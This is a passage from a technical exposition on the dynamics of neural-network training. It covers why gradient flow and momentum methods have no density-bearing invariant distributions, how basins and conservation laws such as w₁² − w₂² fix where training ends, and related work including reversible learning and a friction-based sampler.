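Any invariant probability distribution must therefore put all its probability on critical points. If a starting point x₀ is drawn from such a distribution and gradient flow carries it to xₜ after time t, then xₜ has the same distribution as x₀, so any function has the same average at both points. The proof uses a bounded function that rises with the loss, such as arctan L, because the loss itself could have an infinite average.

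The drop arctan L(x₀) − arctan L(xₜ) is never negative, and it is positive unless x₀ is a critical point. Its average is zero because the two terms have the same finite average. The drop is therefore zero with probability one, so x₀ is a critical point with probability one. The same argument works for any invariant measure of finite total size.

*Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (2020) reaches this conclusion by a different argument, which also covers many losses with kinks. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, almost every trajectory under an invariant distribution keeps returning close to its starting point, but a trajectory can't do this once its loss has fallen.

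If the critical points have zero total volume, no invariant distribution has a density, however weak the contraction is. In a bowl with a curvature of 0.001, distances take about 693 units of time to halve, but the only invariant distribution is still a point mass at the minimum. Fouxon (2011), in *Construction and description of the stationary measure of weakly dissipative dynamical systems*, describes the same abrupt change for dissipative systems (those whose dynamics shrink volume) in general. With no dissipation the stationary measure is uniform, but any amount of dissipation generally makes it singular, meaning that it is concentrated on a set of zero volume.

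The density of a spreading or narrowing distribution therefore cannot converge to an ordinary function. *Remark on the (non)convergence of ensemble densities in dynamical systems* (1998) proves that, for reversible dynamics on a bounded region, the log of the evolving density changes at a constant rate when averaged over any invariant distribution. That rate is zero if the invariant distribution has a density. For the two wells, the log density rises by 2 per unit of time at each minimum and falls by 1 per unit of time at the peak.

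Ramshaw (2019), in *Singular Invariant Probability Densities in Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, proposes treating such limits as generalised functions, like the delta function, an infinitely narrow spike. These functions obey the same stationary equation as ordinary densities, which makes calculations easier. For the two wells, a combination of spikes of any size at −1, 0 and 1 satisfies the equation.

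Invariance therefore cannot determine the probabilities of outcomes. Every distribution over critical points is invariant, even one that puts 99% on the peak, where a run ends only if it starts exactly there. For a gas at fixed energy, ergodicity singled out the microcanonical distribution among those with a density. It cannot single out a distribution for gradient flow, because each critical point is a separate invariant set and a distribution on it has no density.

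LaSalle's principle guarantees that a trajectory confined to a bounded region approaches the set of critical points. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) stresses that this set may be a continuum, as when the minima form a curve, and that the principle doesn't guarantee that the trajectory approaches any single point.

One kind of exception to the proof is an invariant measure of infinite total size, for which the averages in the proof do not exist. Under x′ = −x, for example, the density 1/|x| is invariant away from zero. For the two wells, the density 1/|x − x³| is invariant between the critical points.

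Both densities are proportional to one over the speed, as the runner's was. The runner never stopped, so the total was finite. Gradient flow slows towards zero speed near a critical point, and the total there is infinite. These measures cannot give probabilities for the two wells, because each well has infinite measure and the ratio of two infinite totals is undefined.

The other exception is a flat region with positive volume. A ReLU unit is "dead" if its input is negative for every training example. It then outputs zero throughout training, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. In a model with a single ReLU unit, an incoming weight w, an outgoing weight v and only positive inputs, every setting with w below zero gives the same output, so that half of the parameter space consists entirely of critical points. Gradient flow doesn't move these points, so it preserves volume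 there, and a uniform distribution over any bounded part of the region is invariant and has a density.

In a larger network, a dead unit's weights stay fixed while the other weights keep changing, which may eventually reactivate the unit. While it is dead, volume can still shrink in the directions of the other weights, though not in those of its own. Botev and colleagues set aside constant regions as pathological, and suggest using units whose slope for negative inputs is small rather than zero.

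### Could a change of coordinates restore volume?

The flow x′ = −x preserves length in the coordinate log x. Between the peak at x = 0 and the well at x = 1, the two-well flow also preserves length in the coordinate y = ½ log(x²/(1 − x²)), where it becomes y′ = 1. Near any point that isn't critical, a smooth flow has constant velocity in suitable coordinates. A critic could therefore say that the contraction comes from a poor choice of coordinates.

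Physicists have had a similar dispute about molecular simulations with artificial friction or heating. *On the classical statistical mechanics of non-Hamiltonian systems* (1999) argues that such dynamics need a curved phase space. A factor in the definition of volume compensates for the expansion or contraction and yields an invariant measure. Hoover and Hoover (2019), in *Aspects of Dynamical Simulations, Emphasizing Nosé and Nosé-Hoover Dynamics*, show that a single oscillator with a simulated thermostat can appear to expand, preserve or contract volume, depending on the variables that describe it.

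The objection fails at a nondegenerate minimum. Let H be the Hessian there. To first order, a small displacement u from the minimum follows u′ = −Hu. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse turns u into v = Su, also to first order, where S is the Jacobian of the change at the minimum. The new displacement then follows v′ = −SHS⁻¹v. The matrix −SHS⁻¹ has the same trace as −H, so the divergence at the minimum has the same negative value in all such coordinates.

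The logarithm avoids this result only because it goes to minus infinity at the minimum, so it is not a valid coordinate there. Weighting volume by a smooth function of position doesn't avoid the result. A moving point can enter a region with a larger weight, but a point at the minimum doesn't move, so its weight stays the same while the volume around it shrinks.

A weight that changes over time can compensate for the contraction of volume, but only by growing without limit. In the bowl with curvatures 1 and 4, it must grow as e⁵ᵗ, reaching about 5 × 10²¹ by time 10. *Remarks on non-Hamiltonian statistical mechanics* (2002) criticizes the 1999 proposal on these grounds. The weight obeys the same equation as the probability density, so it becomes singular when a system settles onto an attractor, a set of states towards which nearby trajectories converge.

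Das and Green (2025), in *Phase space volume preserving dynamics for deterministic dynamical systems*, alter the equation that small displacements follow. They split the equation's matrix into a symmetric part, which stretches and shrinks displacements, and an antisymmetric part, which rotates them, and build a volume-preserving evolution from the antisymmetric part alone. Under gradient flow the matrix is minus the Hessian, which is symmetric, so the antisymmetric part is zero. The altered equation therefore leaves every displacement unchanged, so it doesn't show how training moves nearby starting points together or apart.

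Running gradient descent in new coordinates usually produces a new flow, not just the original flow described in those coordinates, because the direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures distance. The new flow's rates of contraction at a minimum can differ from the original ones, but they are all still positive if the curvatures are positive.

The proof of the result about invariant distributions uses only the fact that the loss falls, so the result doesn't depend on volume. The loss at a given setting of the weights is the same in any coordinates, so no choice of coordinates could give gradient flow a finite invariant measure away from its critical points.

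### Probabilities from basins of attraction

Each minimum has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to it. With two wells, the basin of the right well is the positive numbers and the basin of the left well is the negative numbers. The probability of converging to a minimum is the probability of its basin under the initialization distribution.

Suppose x starts from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The probability that x is positive is about 0.69, the same as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −0.5. The right well therefore has probability of about 0.69 and the left well about 0.31. The peak has probability zero because it is a single point.

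The difference between the wells comes entirely from the initialization distribution, as the table shows. Both basins are infinitely long, and the loss near one minimum is a mirror image of the loss near the other, so neither length nor local shape distinguishes the wells. Counting minima and applying the principle of indifference would suggest 0.5 for each well, which misses the difference.

| Starting distribution | Probability of the right well |
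|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, variance 1 | 0.69 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 0.50 |
| Normal, mean −0.5, variance 1 | 0.31 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, variance 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Uniform from −1 to 3 | 0.75 |

If the right well were a hundred times as sharply curved and the peak stayed at 0, points would converge on it much faster, but a point drawn from the original starting distribution would still end up there with probability 0.69.

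Moving the peak does change the probability. The flow x′ = −(x + 1)(x − a)(x − 1) keeps the minima at −1 and 1 but puts the peak at a. Setting a = −0.5 raises the right well's probability from 0.69 to 0.84. The curvature is then 3 at the right minimum and 1 at the left, so the more sharply curved minimum is also the more probable one.

Gradient flow without noise never moves a point from one basin to another, so each basin keeps its initial probability throughout training. The starting distribution matters much less for a gas that mixes well.

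The basins of a network with many weights are harder to describe than "positive" and "negative". But Maclaurin and colleagues point out that a training run from a random start is a draw from the pushforward of the initialization distribution, so one can estimate a basin's probability by training repeatedly from fresh starting weights and counting how often the runs end there. For the two wells, 100 runs would estimate the probability of 0.69 with a standard error of about 0.05.

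## A two-weight network with a curve of perfect solutions

In the two-well loss, each minimum was a single point. Researchers used to expect something similar in large networks, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). They thought separate training runs would end at isolated minima with high loss between them. In 2018 two groups found that they could join the end points of separate runs with a curve of almost constant loss. This is called *mode connectivity*, and it also appears in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026). The curves usually bend. The loss typically rises along a straight line between two end points, though often not after researchers correct for symmetries such as the order of the neurons.

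When the minima form a connected set, we need to know how training spreads probability along the set, not only how the basins of separate minima compare. The smallest network with this problem has two weights.

### Gradient flow towards a hyperbola

The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Its training data consist of one example, with input 1 and target 1, so half the squared error is:

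L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

The loss is zero on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. More generally, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that for linear networks with l square weight matrices and full-rank data, the minima form 2ˡ⁻¹ separate pieces, however wide the layers are.

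Write r = w₁w₂ − 1 for the error. Gradient flow is then:

dw₁/dt = −r w₂

dw₂/dt = −r w₁

The derivative of w₁'s velocity with respect to w₁ is −w₂², and the derivative of w₂'s velocity with respect to w₂ is −w₁². The divergence is their sum, −(w₁² + w₂²). It is negative everywhere except at the origin, a saddle where it is zero, so this flow never expands area.

On the hyperbola, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss doesn't change. The other eigenvalue is the curvature across the hyperbola, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5).

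The flow thus squeezes a patch of starting points onto the hyperbola, where each point stops moving. As with the two wells, every probability distribution over these fixed points is invariant, so invariance doesn't determine how probability is spread along the curve.

### A quantity that stays constant

Although the flow shrinks area, it never changes h = w₁² − w₂². The rate of change of h is:

2w₁(−r w₂) − 2w₂(−r w₁) = 0

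This determines the end point. On the hyperbola w₁²w₂² = 1, so w₁² + w₂² = √(h² + 4), and therefore:

w₁² = (√(h² + 4) + h)/2

w₂² = (√(h² + 4) − h)/2

The flow from (2, 0), where h is 4, goes to about (2.06, 0.49), and the flow from (0.5, 0.5), where h is 0, goes to (1, 1). The sum w₁ + w₂ keeps its sign, which determines the branch the flow reaches. If the sum is zero, the flow goes to the saddle at the origin, but this has probability zero when the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density.

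Each solution has its own basin, a curve of starting points that all have the same h. Yen-Chi Chen (2020), in *Solution manifold and Its Statistical Applications*, proves a similar result for solution sets defined by several equations. Under smoothness conditions, the starting points that flow to a given solution form a surface with as many dimensions as there are equations, and the flow meets the solution set at right angles. The two-weight network has one equation, w₁w₂ = 1, so its basins are curves.

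A curve has zero area, so each individual solution has probability zero. The probability of ending on a stretch of the hyperbola is still the probability of starting in its basin, which gives a density along the hyperbola. Chen describes this density as the pushforward of the starting distribution onto the solution set.

The flow shrinks area to zero, but it can either stretch or shrink distances along the solution set. Two nearby starting points that mirror each other across the diagonal w₁ = w₂ end half as far apart as they began if their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), and twice as far apart if it is (2, 2).

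### The distribution of solutions

Suppose the initialization distribution makes w₁ and w₂ independent standard normal variables. We can write h as (w₁ + w₂)(w₁ − w₂). The sum and the difference are independent normal variables with variance 2, so h is twice the product of two independent standard normal variables. Its density is:

p(h) = K₀(|h|/2)/(2π)

Here K₀ is a modified Bessel function, which grows like −log x as x approaches zero. The density of h therefore goes to infinity at h = 0, although the probability that h falls in a short interval around zero is still small. The density peaks there because h changes slowly near the origin, where the starting density is highest, so many starts have h close to zero.

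Training therefore tends to end at balanced solutions, whose two weights have similar sizes. About 59% of runs end with h between −1 and 1, so the larger weight in absolute value ends below 1.27 in size. About 7% end with a weight larger than 2 in size. The infinite peak remains if we measure position by length along the hyperbola instead of by h, because h changes smoothly and at a positive rate with length.

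Length is a poor substitute for this distribution. The hyperbola is infinitely long, so no probability distribution is uniform over it. Cutting the curve off makes a uniform distribution possible, but the probabilities then depend on the cutoff. The balanced stretch, where the larger weight is below 1.27, has a probability of about 4% if the curve ends where a weight reaches 10, and about 0.35% if it ends at 100. A log-uniform measure on w₁ also has infinite total mass.

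The initialization distribution determines how strongly training favours balance. The table gives results for independent normal weights with mean zero and different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the starting weights | Probability that the larger weight ends below 1.27 | Probability that the larger weight ends above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
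| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Unequal standard deviations break the symmetry between the weights. If w₁ starts with a standard deviation of 2 and w₂ with 1, w₁ ends as the larger weight in about 70% of runs.

A dissipative flow can therefore preserve information about its starting point. As time goes on, we can infer less and less about the starting error from the end point, but we can still recover h exactly. The starting distribution of h and the probability of each branch together determine the measure on the solutions.

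In this network the measure has no effect on behaviour, because every solution computes the same function. But large networks that fit their training data equally well can treat new inputs differently. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that language models without a straight low-loss path between them generalize in different ways.

### The symmetry behind the conserved quantity

Multiplying w₁ by a positive number c and dividing w₂ by c doesn't change the product w₁w₂, so it doesn't change the loss. If c is slightly above 1, this moves the weights in the direction (w₁, −w₂). The loss therefore has no slope in that direction, which means its gradient is perpendicular to (w₁, −w₂). Since (w₁, −w₂) is half the gradient of h, a step along the loss gradient doesn't change h to first order.

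Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, compare such results to Noether's theorem, which links the symmetries of a mechanical system to conserved quantities such as momentum. They describe three kinds of symmetry in networks:

- *Rescaling:* Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its output by c, so dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. Gradient flow conserves the sum of squares of the incoming weights and bias minus the sum of squares of the outgoing weights.
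- *Scaling:* Batch normalization adjusts a neuron's input to a standard size, so multiplying all the incoming weights and the bias by the same number has no effect. Their sum of squares stays constant.
- *Translation:* A softmax layer turns scores into probabilities, which don't change if every score rises by the same amount. The weights from any one feature to all the scores therefore keep a constant sum.

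A symmetry yields a conserved quantity in this way only if the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function, as Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis explain in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026). Rotating a plane moves the point (x, y) in the direction (−y, x), which is not a gradient. For rotations, the usual formula gives a quantity that is always zero, as *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) points out.

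The analogy with mechanics has another limit, because a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the training dynamics, as *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) stresses. Gradient flow moves straight from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ maps this path to one from (1, 0.25) to (2, 0.5), with the same loss at each corresponding point. Gradient flow can't follow the new path, because h rises along it from 0.94 to 3.75. Since the symmetry moves a solution along the hyperbola and changes its h, the value of h can distinguish solutions on the same branch.

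### Conservation laws in larger networks

In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré showed how to count such laws. They take all the directions the gradient could have at a given setting of the weights, for any possible training data, and add the further directions that can be reached by alternating between these. The number of independent conservation laws is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions. In the two-weight network the gradient always lies along (w₂, w₁), which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 law.

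For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the method generally gives the rescaling law above for each hidden neuron and shows that there are no other laws. A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and no biases has 5,500 weights but only 50 laws.

Training on a particular dataset can preserve information that these laws don't capture, because the laws must hold for every dataset. Suppose a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trains on one example with both inputs equal to 1. Both weights always change by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. This difference doesn't count as a law, because training on an example with inputs 1 and 2 would change it. But on the first dataset, w₁ − w₂ determines the end point as fully as h does for the two-weight network.

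*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the count of conservation laws to modern architectures. Many of these use skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. That input doesn't depend on the block's weights, so the block has the same laws as it would without the connection. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, a two-layer block has one law for each hidden channel.

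Transformers contain attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. Each attention layer has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, and gradient flow conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ, which are matrix versions of w₁² − w₂². If the layer has a single attention head and the matrices meet a rank condition, every conservation law follows from these two. Most transformers use several heads per layer. The same two laws hold for each head, but nobody has shown that there are no others. The analysis also omits the normalization layers that transformers normally contain.

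### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, which break these laws. For the two-weight network with step size a, Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, gives an exact rule for the value of h after one step:

new h = (1 − a²r²) h

Squaring the updated weights and subtracting gives the rule. Each step shrinks h as long as |ar| is above zero and below √2, so a large error moves the weights towards balance, and h stops changing once the error is zero. In a run from (2, 0) with a step size of 0.1, h falls from 4 to about 3.94. With a step size of 0.4, h falls to about 3.06 and the run ends near (1.83, 0.55).

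The step size also limits where a run can settle. Near the hyperbola, each step multiplies a small error by about 1 − a(w₁² + w₂²). If the curvature w₁² + w₂² is above 2/a, the error grows and changes sign at every step. For a = 0.4, this means a run can't settle at any solution with h above about 4.58 or below about −4.58. Gradient flow would take about 4% of standard normal starts to these solutions. Hofmann shows that oscillations near such a solution move h toward zero until the weights reach a flatter part of the hyperbola, where the oscillations die out. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis find the same behaviour in a smoothed model of the oscillations, and note that h generally stops changing before it reaches zero. If the targets are noisy, the error never dies out, and h keeps moving toward zero.

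In larger networks, finite steps don't always favour balance. Kunin and colleagues derive a correction that depends on the difference between the squared gradients of two groups of weights. In the two-weight network the correction always pushes h towards zero, but in general the difference can have either sign. Their equations closely matched the training of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. One version of VGG-16 has 12,751 combinations of weights to which such equations apply.

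Marcotte and colleagues bound the expected change in a conserved quantity under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random batches of data. If the gradients stay bounded, this change is at most proportional to the squared step size times the number of steps. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound. Experiments on an image network and a transformer agreed with the predicted scaling, but the image runs lasted only 50 steps.

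Changing the algorithm can change the conserved quantity. Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified version of Adam, a popular optimizer, that moves every weight at the same speed and uses only the sign of each weight's slope to choose the direction. In the two-weight network, it conserves |w₁| − |w₂| instead of w₁² − w₂². Starting from (2, 0), it therefore ends at about (2.41, 0.41), whereas gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49). In larger two-layer linear networks, they found no conservation laws for this algorithm in numerical tests.

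### Weight decay

Programmers often add *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ times its size. Under gradient flow with weight decay, h shrinks exponentially:

h(t) = h(0) e^(−2λt)

If λ is 0.01, h halves about every 35 units of time, while a small error near (1, 1) halves in about 0.35 units. So a run can reach a very low loss long before it loses most of the information about its starting h. In a model of training with momentum, *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) identifies weight decay as the only force that pulls weights back along such symmetry directions.

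At any finite time, multiplying h by e^(2λt) recovers its starting value. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for standard losses, every conservation law under weight decay comes from an ordinary law in this way.

As time goes to infinity, h goes to zero. If λ is below 1, the loss plus the weight-decay penalty has two minima instead of a curve of them, one where both weights equal √(1 − λ) and one where both equal −√(1 − λ). With λ at 0.01, these are about (0.995, 0.995) and (−0.995, −0.995). The sign of w₁ + w₂ still determines which one a run reaches, so each has probability 1/2 under the standard normal starting distribution.

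## Momentum with friction

Under gradient flow, the current weights alone determine where they move next. Most optimizers for large networks add *momentum*, which gives each weight a velocity that carries over from step to step. The state of training then consists of the weights and their velocities, like positions and velocities in mechanics, so a network with d weights has a phase space of 2d dimensions.

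In continuous time, the weights move like a particle that rolls over the loss surface against friction:

x″ + γx′ + ∇L(x) = 0

Here x stands for all the weights and γ for the strength of the friction. Writing v for the velocity gives two equations:

x′ = v

v′ = −∇L(x) − γv

Maddison, Paulin and colleagues (2018), in *Hamiltonian Descent Methods*, describe this motion as the sum of Hamilton's equations, which preserve volume, and a field that only shrinks the velocity. The rate of change of x doesn't depend on x, and the slope of the loss doesn't depend on v, so only the friction term contributes to the divergence. It contributes −γ for each weight:

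div = −γd

After time t, the volume factor is therefore e^(−γdt), whatever the loss.

### Equal contraction at peaks and in wells

In the two-well loss with γ = 1, area in phase space shrinks as fast at the peak as in the wells. Near the peak, small displacements grow at rate 0.62 in one direction and shrink at rate 1.62 in another, so the rates sum to −1. Near either well, displacements spiral inwards, shrinking at rate 0.5 in both dimensions, so the rates also sum to −1.

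Runs converge because friction reduces their energy, |v|²/2 + L(x), at rate γ|v|². *Conformal Symplectic Optimization for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues instead that the contraction of phase-space volume inhibits unstable behaviour and leads to convergence. But at the peak, nearby runs separate exponentially even as the area between them shrinks.

By the same argument as for gradient flow, every invariant probability distribution puts all its probability on states that never lose energy. These are the states with zero velocity at critical points.

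Ghosh (2024), in *Invariant measures for some dissipative systems from the Jacobi last multiplier*, derives invariant measures with densities for some damped systems, but these measures have infinite total size, as in gradient flow. For example, the density for one weight on a flat loss is proportional to 1/|v|.

The factor e^(−γdt) describes volume in phase space, not in the space of weights, so it doesn't give the distribution of the trained weights. On a flat loss, a run that starts at x₀ with velocity v₀ coasts to x₀ + v₀/γ. Phase-space volume shrinks towards zero, yet if the starting velocities are independent of the starting weights, the final weights are more spread out than the initial ones. Training also usually starts with zero velocity, in which case the starting distribution already has zero volume in phase space.

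### One step of the heavy-ball method

The *heavy-ball method*, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, uses finite steps:

v becomes βv − η∇L(x)

x becomes x + v

The step size is η, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much velocity carries over. The first update multiplies each velocity by β and then shifts it by an amount that depends only on x. The shift doesn't change volume, so this update multiplies volume by β^d, where d is the number of weights. The second update shifts each position by an amount that depends only on v, so it preserves volume. The determinant of the whole step is therefore exactly β^d, for any differentiable loss and any step size.

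The full Jacobian confirms this. For one weight and curvature k, its determinant is (1 − ηk)β + ηkβ = β.

A common choice is β = 0.9. If each halving of volume counts as one bit, each step loses log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.152 bits per weight, and 100 steps lose about 15 bits per weight. For a network with a million weights, a single step divides phase-space volume by about 2 to the power of 152,000.

If β is zero, the method becomes ordinary gradient descent. The determinant in phase space is then zero, because the old position alone determines both the new velocity and the new position. But the map from old position to new position can still preserve or expand volume, depending on the curvatures.

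Nesterov's accelerated gradient evaluates the slope at the look-ahead point x + βv instead of x. For one weight, this changes the volume factor to β(1 − ηk), where k is the curvature at the look-ahead point. With β = 0.9 and ηk = 0.1, the factor is 0.81. Where the loss curves downwards, the factor is above β and can exceed 1.

Muehlebach and Jordan (2019), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Nesterov Acceleration*, show that at the standard step size, Nesterov's method can map different states to the same state, because the volume factor is zero where ηk = 1. For smaller steps, they use the shrinking area to show that at least one run approaches the minimum at the accelerated rate. They need a separate argument, based on an energy-like quantity, to show that all runs do.

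### Running training backwards

In exact arithmetic, heavy-ball training is reversible as long as β isn't zero. Subtracting the velocity from the position gives the previous position, and one can then compute the gradient there and solve for the previous velocity. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, wanted to reverse training to calculate how its result depends on settings such as the step size. That calculation works backwards through every step and needs the weights at each one, which would take too much memory to store.

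When a computer multiplies a velocity by 0.9, it rounds the result and loses the last digits. Reversing the step divides by 0.9, which magnifies the rounding error. After 100 such divisions, the error is about 38,000 times larger.

Maclaurin and colleagues therefore save the lost digits in an "information buffer", which is one large integer. They store each velocity as an integer and write β as a ratio, such as 9/10. Suppose the velocity is 1234 and the buffer is 57. One multiplication by 9/10 then works as follows:

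1. Divide 1234 by 10, which gives 123 with remainder 4.
2. Multiply the buffer by 10 and add the remainder, which gives 574.
3. Multiply 123 by 9, which gives 1107.
4. Divide the buffer by 9, which gives 63 with remainder 7, and add this remainder to the velocity.

The new velocity is 1114 and the new buffer is 63. Reversing the steps recovers 1234 and 57 exactly. Without the last step, the buffer would grow tenfold with each update, adding 3.3 bits. The last step moves a digit back into the velocity, which reduces the growth to a factor of about 10/9, or 0.152 bits, equal to the loss of volume. This method uses about 200 times less memory than storing a 32-bit number for each weight at every step. With β = 0.98, it uses about a thousand times less.

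Gradient descent with momentum can contract phase-space volume by β^d at every step without losing any information about the initial weights, although Maclaurin and colleagues conclude that "optimization necessarily discards information". On a flat loss, a run with zero starting velocity never moves, so its final weights equal its initial weights. The contraction therefore doesn't measure how much information about the initial weights is lost.

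### Conformal symplectic structure

Hamilton's equations preserve a sum of areas as well as volume. Two small displacements from the same state span a parallelogram, which one can project onto the plane formed by each position coordinate and its momentum. The sum of the projections' signed areas stays constant, and mathematicians call such motion *symplectic*. With friction of strength γ, the sum shrinks by the same factor e^(−γt) for every parallelogram, and they call the motion *conformal symplectic*.

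This property implies that volume contracts uniformly. It also implies the stricter rule that long-run rates of stretching and shrinking come in pairs, with each pair summing to −γ. The rates at the peak and in the wells of the two-well loss are examples.

*Conformal Symplectic and Relativistic Optimization* (França, Sulam and colleagues, 2019) proves that the heavy-ball method has this structure exactly, with a factor of β per step. *Optimization with Momentum* (Muehlebach and Jordan, 2020) arrives at a similar description by splitting each step into a friction step, which shrinks the velocity, and a symplectic step. Nesterov's method lacks the structure because its contraction depends on the curvature.

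Near a minimum, the heavy-ball method with β = 0.9 shrinks errors by about 5% per step in every direction whose curvature k puts ηk between 0.0026 and 3.8. The curvature can therefore vary by a factor of about 1,400 without changing the rate. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies each error by 1 − ηk, so its rate depends on the curvature.

França and colleagues also find that Nesterov's extra contraction can speed up convergence slightly but makes the method less stable. When β = 0.9, the heavy-ball method converges in a bowl if ηk is below 3.8, while Nesterov's method needs ηk below about 1.36.

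### Which well a run reaches

Basins of attraction still determine the probability of reaching each minimum, but a basin is now a set of position-velocity pairs, and its shape depends on the friction.

On the two-well loss with γ = 0.5, a run that starts at rest between 0 and about 1.69 ends in the right well. A run that starts at rest between about 1.69 and 2.32 crosses the peak once and ends in the left well, and one that starts at rest between about 2.32 and 2.95 crosses it twice and ends in the right well. If the starting position is uniform from −1 to 3, a run that starts at rest ends in the right well with probability about 0.58, compared with 0.75 under gradient flow. Phase-space area contracts at the same rate in both wells, so the contraction doesn't explain why one is more probable.

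With weaker friction, the bands of starting positions become narrower and more numerous. Any reasonably smooth distribution over high-energy starts then gives nearly the same probabilities, as with the roulette wheel.

Phase-space area determines these probabilities. A particle that rolls over the peak into a well stays there if it loses its remaining energy above the peak to friction during one trip around the well. For weak friction, the energy lost on this trip is γ times the area of the loop it traces in phase space. The chance of ending in each well is therefore proportional to the area of its loop. For the two-well loss, the loops have equal areas, so each well has a probability of about 1/2. This reasoning applies to a single weight when friction is weak and the run starts well above the peak. A run that starts at rest at 0.5 never has enough energy to leave the right well.

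### Sampling solutions with friction

*Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) uses friction to find many solutions for the same network. Its sampler, DIMS, treats the graph of the loss as a curved surface. A particle starts at a trained solution with a random velocity and moves over the surface under gravity and friction until it comes to rest at another minimum. Repeating this gives a collection of networks that fit the training data about equally well but may disagree on other inputs, and this disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.

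The friction force grows with the square of the speed, so fast particles lose energy quickly. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the states with no more than the starting energy form a closed and bounded set, the particle approaches the set of states in which it is at rest at a critical point. If every saddle has a direction of downward curvature, the particle almost surely approaches local minima. They also prove a lower bound on the length of the particle's path. If the particle starts and ends at the lowest possible loss, the bound is 0.71 divided by the friction coefficient, or about 7 for a coefficient of 0.1.

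They say convergence takes a finite time, but their bound covers only the time until the particle first moves slowly, which can also happen at the top of a swing, far from any minimum. If the particle slides along a perfectly flat valley floor, this type of friction fades so fast that the distance travelled grows with the logarithm of time. In a circular valley, the particle would keep circling ever more slowly, and the sample would depend on when the programmer stopped the run.

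In experiments, DIMS mostly did better than the Riemannian Laplace approximation, a related method without gravity or friction. It assigned higher probability to the correct answers on four of six small classification tasks. With an image network of about 44,000 weights, DIMS reached 95.0% accuracy on handwritten digits and 81.4% on pictures of clothing, compared with 95.3% and 76.7% for the older method. DIMS was also better at giving high uncertainty to unfamiliar kinds of images. Its main drawback is the amount of computation needed to simulate the motion of so many weights.

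The sampler's probabilities come from the distribution of starting velocities. Jacobsen and colleagues use a normal distribution that favours high speeds in directions where the loss is nearly flat. They call this choice heuristic and say users can choose another. A different distribution would generally give the same solutions different probabilities.

### A Hamiltonian that changes over time

Damped motion does obey Hamilton's equations in suitable variables. If p = e^(γt)v is a rescaled momentum, then x and p follow Hamilton's equations for the *Caldirola–Kanai Hamiltonian*:

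H = e^(−γt)|p|²/2 + e^(γt)L(x)

Liouville's theorem still holds when the Hamiltonian depends on time, so the motion preserves volume in x and p. One might therefore hope to use this volume to assign probabilities to trained weights.

But the rescaling only hides the contraction. With γ = 1, one unit of p corresponds to a velocity of 1 at time 0 but only 0.000045 at time 10. On the loss 2x², a patch of starting states becomes about 150 times narrower in x and about 150 times taller in p by time 10, apart from oscillations, so its area stays the same even as the weights converge to the minimum.

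This Hamiltonian doesn't have a stationary distribution either, because its value changes along each trajectory, leaving no fixed energy surface on which to define a microcanonical distribution. *On dissipative symplectic integration with applications to gradient-based optimization* (2020) restores a conserved energy by adding two dimensions to the system, so that time becomes a coordinate. This helps in designing algorithms that closely follow the continuous motion. But the time coordinate always increases, so no probability distribution over the larger space can be stationary.

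*Liouville's Theorem and the canonical measure for nonconservative systems from contact geometry* (Bravetti and Tapias, 2014) adds a single variable s instead. For a damped particle, the quantity h = |v|²/2 + L(x) + γs shrinks exponentially, and the density |h|^(−(d+1)) is invariant away from h = 0. The paper includes a constant to normalize this density, but no finite constant can do so, because the density's integral is infinite near h = 0.

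### Friction as part of a larger system

Physical friction turns motion into heat. When a marble comes to rest in a bowl, the molecules of the bowl and the air move slightly faster. If nothing else interacts with them, the marble and these molecules form a closed system that preserves phase-space volume. The same is true of a computer and its surroundings. Maclaurin and colleagues compare the decay of momentum to friction that heats the environment, and their buffer works similarly on a small scale. The velocity shrinks, but together with the buffer it retains everything needed to reverse the step.

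Volume in the larger system doesn't imply a uniform measure on the weights. One would derive a measure on the marble's position by adding up the volume of all the molecular states compatible with each position. At equilibrium this gives the canonical distribution, in which probability density falls exponentially with the marble's height.

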